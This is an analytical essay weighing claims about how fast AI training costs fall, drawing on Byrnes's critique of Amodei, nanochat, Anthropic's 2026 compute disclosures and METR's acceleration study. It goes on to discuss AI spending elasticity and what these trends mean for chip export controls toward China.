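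Byrnes suspects that double-counting explains part of the rest. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also counts the additional chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same progress twice. In another of Byrnes's examples, a new chip supports less precise but cheaper arithmetic, and engineers adapt the training software to use it. If costs fall by 1.3x, the company might credit its algorithms with a gain that already appears in the chip's specifications.

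Published utilisation figures fit the first example. A comment on Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers were working hard to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew. The commenter was objecting to an earlier draft, in which Byrnes allowed up to 20x for such optimisations, but the figures make 16,000x even harder to explain.

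### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

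Byrnes suggests that the 600x fall might be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data. The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year. The others are rough guesses. Without the hardware gains, the fall is 100x, or 1.9x a year.

| Evidence | Period | Scale | Includes better data? | Gain per year |
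|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured gains plus published estimates | 2012-2023 | 10¹⁵ FLOP | Yes | 1.5x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2012-2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | No | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | 2019-2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Yes | 1.57x |
| Nanochat without hardware gains | 2019-2026 | GPT-2's level | Yes | 1.9x |
| Nanochat, total cost | 2019-2026 | GPT-2's level | Yes | 2.5x |

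Only the last row matches the broad reading of Amodei's claim. It covers a level of capability that was already seven years old, and inventions that help only in very large runs contribute little at that level.

### Does the objection survive?

Amodei gave 4x a year as "the number today", after a probable speed-up since 2020, not as a rate that had held for seven years. If the rate was 1.68x until 2020 and then rose smoothly to 4x by 2025, the seven-year total would be about 330x, which is less than the fall in cost that Byrnes accepts for nanochat.

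Byrnes considers this reading too generous. He argues that the easiest discoveries should have come early. Amodei also wrote that companies occasionally find multipliers of 10x. Three of those would give 1,000x, so Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in at least 3,000x over the period. But that calculation assumes the multipliers don't overlap, and the experiments found that they overlap a great deal. Commenters replied that the number of researchers has grown, which could outweigh the loss of easy discoveries. The catch-up rates of 16x and more that Scher found for 2023 to 2025 also suggest recent acceleration, though comparisons that start from inefficient models are open to doubt.

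Commentators also disagree about whether better data counts toward the compute multipliers. Byrnes thinks it doesn't, since Amodei's examples do not mention data. One commenter had assumed it does, because programs do much of the data filtering. If the 4x measures total cost, it should include both the savings from better data and the cost of that data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), put the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Estimates based on training compute exclude this spending.

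The commenter who collected the utilisation figures also offered an example of a large gain without distillation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, DeepMind's Gopher matched the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. A bigger problem is that Gopher came out in 2021 and the less efficient models in 2023, so the comparison shows how much developers can differ in efficiency but doesn't measure a yearly rate of improvement.

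If 4x means a fall in total cost, Byrnes's example about cheaper arithmetic is no longer an objection, because the saving is real whether it comes from the chip or the software. Someone would double-count only by multiplying the 4x by a separate hardware gain. The utilisation example is still a valid objection. A company could have trained the older, smaller model on the older, smaller cluster at 60% utilisation all along, so returning to 60% on a larger cluster does not make the old capability any cheaper.

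The broad reading accounts for much less of the 16,000x. Hardware explains about 6x of it, which leaves around 2,600x for everything else, compared with the 100x in nanochat. Byrnes is therefore right that 4x cannot plausibly describe the whole period on either reading. His argument is much weaker against a rate that reached 4x only around 2025 and only in the largest training runs. Testing that would require the comparison Davidson describes, in which a company such as Anthropic runs last year's methods and this year's at the same large budget.

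## Where the savings went: spending, training runs and export controls

Whatever the exact rate at which costs fall, Amodei's reinvestment claim implies three predictions that can be checked against spending records: total spending on AI rises, individual training runs cost more, and developers use their savings to build better models instead of cutting their budgets. One prediction can hold while another fails. For example, a company might double its computing budget and use the whole increase to serve customers.

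### When cheaper AI leads to more spending

After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI agreed with Nadella that AI spending would probably rise, but warned against relying on the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption. Better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money, but using water more efficiently has often led people to use more of it.

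The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price of a given capability falls to a quarter and the elasticity is ε, buyers want 4^ε times as much and their spending changes by a factor of 4^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity | Amount bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | halves |
| 1 | 4x | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8x | doubles |

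The weaker version of Amodei's claim, in which a company keeps its budget and gets a better model, corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The stronger version, in which the savings cause it to spend more, requires an elasticity above 1. Epoch AI uses a related measure with the same threshold of 1, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers replace other things with AI.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a strong response. Under the performance effect, a better algorithm improves the results a developer can expect from its largest training run, making the run a better investment. Under what the essay calls the substitution effect, cheaper AI replaces other inputs, especially human labour, and customers buy more of it. The access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, gives leading developers no such reason to spend. Distillation mostly produces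 an access effect, but Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to V3's architecture to help at larger scales too.

The essay also includes a good counterexample to its own forecast. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades, spending on computers grew faster than the economy, reaching about 1% of US GDP by 2000. The share then fell to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI wrote the essay, even though computers kept getting cheaper. One possible reason is saturation, since someone who already has a smartphone gets little use from a second. Epoch AI thinks AI spending could avoid this pattern if AI can replace workers, whose pay makes up about 60% of GDP. Falling costs alone do not guarantee that AI will be able to do so.

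Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending, but this does not show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have paid for larger models anyway because larger models kept working better. Spending can also lead to efficiency gains, because companies discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips.

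### Total spending in 2026

The prediction that total spending would rise has held at the leading American developers. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year.

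If costs fell fourfold a year and nothing else affected demand, a fourfold rise in spending would imply an elasticity of 2. But many other things affected demand, including new products, more customers and competition for investors' money, so the true elasticity could be much lower. The figures do show that Anthropic did not cut its overall budget as AI became cheaper.

### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations

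The evidence on individual training runs is less favourable to Amodei. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

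This ceiling is only about 2.6 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At DeepSeek-V3's reported cost per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million. Ten such runs would cost less than $2 billion, or about 5% of Anthropic's compute spending at its current annual rate. Anthropic's chips and methods differ from DeepSeek's, but the estimate would have to be about ten times too low for these runs to make up most of that spending.

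Training runs may still have become more expensive. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $20-40 million in early 2024, a $190 million run two years later would cost 5-9 times as much. Anthropic's total compute spending, growing 4x a year, would have risen 16x over the same period. Most training runs therefore probably took a shrinking share of the budget.

The largest models may be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs on LessWrong, points out in a reply to backslashN that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He supposes Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶, and guesses that the next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He had expected 6 × 10²⁷ for a 2027 frontier model, but that assumed cheaper, less precise arithmetic.

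| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at V3's cost per operation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under $190 million |
| Fable 5.0, Nesov's supposition | 3 × 10²⁶ | about $560 million |
| Anthropic's next larger model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | about $2.8 billion |

If Nesov is right about Fable, its training cost 14-28 times as much as Sonnet's, so spending on Anthropic's largest run roughly kept pace with the company's total budget. If Fable was also below 10²⁶, spending on the largest run grew more slowly than the budget. Anthropic has not published a figure for any individual model, so the prediction about costlier runs remains unresolved for the company's own models, where it matters most.

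In his January 2025 essay, Amodei forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, probably in 2026 or 2027. Even Nesov's guess for the next run is well below that, unless the forecast includes the cost of building the data centres and doing the research. But according to 机器之心's summary of a later post by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing restricted its research.

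Anthropic made the disclosure while arguing about regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. Evidence that strong models need little compute supports that request. But co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also acknowledges that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively.

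### Experiments and better models

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at the three companies it examined. Serving users also takes chips, and You's total does not show how Anthropic divides its spending between customers and research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate compute and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Publishing such figures regularly would show whether the share for experiments is growing.

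The spending did coincide with better models. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9 and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An unreleased model from November scored 186.3.

Amodei's prediction that companies would spend the savings on more capable models therefore holds up well, provided that "training smarter models" includes the research behind them. But "entirely" is too strong. The price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year, so customers have received part of the savings.

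An outside investigation supports the view that research, more than larger training runs, has driven Anthropic's recent progress. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that help from AI systems accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

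The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, so the newer period covers only about a year. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

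Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles research compute to match. The labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the compute by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together they double it, with labour contributing 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

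The split assumes that Anthropic expanded research compute in proportion, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. If chips were scarce or became more expensive as Anthropic bought more, it would have expanded less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. It is also unclear how to divide the credit, because the extra chips might have been of little use without AI to write and run the experiments. But METR's finding about training compute does not answer the objection, since compute for experiments is a separate part of the budget. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic responded to more productive research by buying more compute. That is close to the stronger version of Amodei's claim, except that the compute went to experiments and not necessarily to larger final runs.

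### Does reinvestment make export controls more important?

Amodei uses the reinvestment claim to defend limits on chip sales to China. If developers everywhere adopt the same efficiency gains and spend the savings on better models, the developers with the most chips still have the best models. He concludes that export controls matter even more than before.

His toy example supports only the weaker conclusion that chips matter as much as they did before. A developer with $100 million scores 60% and one with $25 million scores 48%. After a fourfold efficiency gain, they score 72% and 60%, so the gap is still 12 points. For chips to matter more, a given lead would have to become more valuable as models improve, or the gains would have to be larger for developers with more compute, as they are with scale-dependent innovations.

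Meanwhile, the access effect has let the poorer developer reach the 60% that only its rival could afford a year earlier. If the concern is a particular dangerous capability, then, export controls buy a delay. A developer with r times less compute must wait until costs have fallen by a factor of r, which takes ln(r) ÷ ln(g) years if costs fall by a factor of g each year:

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay with 14 times less compute | Delay with 25 times less compute |
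|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 4x | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 10x | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 16x | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

Amodei's essay contains a tension, because a faster shift in the curve makes DeepSeek's low cost look more ordinary but also reduces the time gained through export controls.

The compute gaps in the table are close to current ones. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its flagship delivers about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

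The gap between individual data centres is smaller but still large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

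Chinese models lag much less than Chinese chips do. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline estimate of up to nine months for the models' lag. If Chinese developers had 25 times less compute, a lag that short would require the cost of reaching a given capability to fall by more than 70x a year. More likely, the comparison with Huawei's output exaggerates their disadvantage, because they also have Nvidia chips, can concentrate their computing power on a few models and can learn from stronger models through distillation.

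Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for controls that aim to prevent a single training run. At 40% of their theoretical speed, chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. The number of chips would not stop a Chinese developer, though Huawei's chips might not reach that speed and the developer would still need Anthropic's methods to get a comparable model. For the same reason, commenters replying to backslashN worry that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss covert projects. Larger runs would be harder to carry out. The 3 × 10²⁶ operations that Nesov supposes for Fable 5.0 would take the same chips three and a half months, and his guess for the next model would take them about a year and a half.

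In a rebuttal to Amodei's essay, a Chinese engineer argued that nobody can reverse the diffusion of AI. The argument is convincing for capabilities that already exist, especially once developers have published their methods or released their models for download. It is weaker against controls meant to slow advances that nobody has made yet.

Amodei's case for export controls is strongest when the aim is to slow that advance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop, and Anthropic's spending suggests that much of the value of chips now lies in research. In the model Tadepalli uses, a country with the same research labour but 25 times less research compute would make software progress about 4.3 times more slowly (25^0.45). Copying would narrow the difference, so the controls would work better if American companies also kept their discoveries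 secret. RAND's commentary on DeepSeek favours smarter export controls over abandoning them. The 2026 evidence supports that position if the controls aim to limit China's total computing power for research and for serving users, since China can already obtain enough compute for one strong model.
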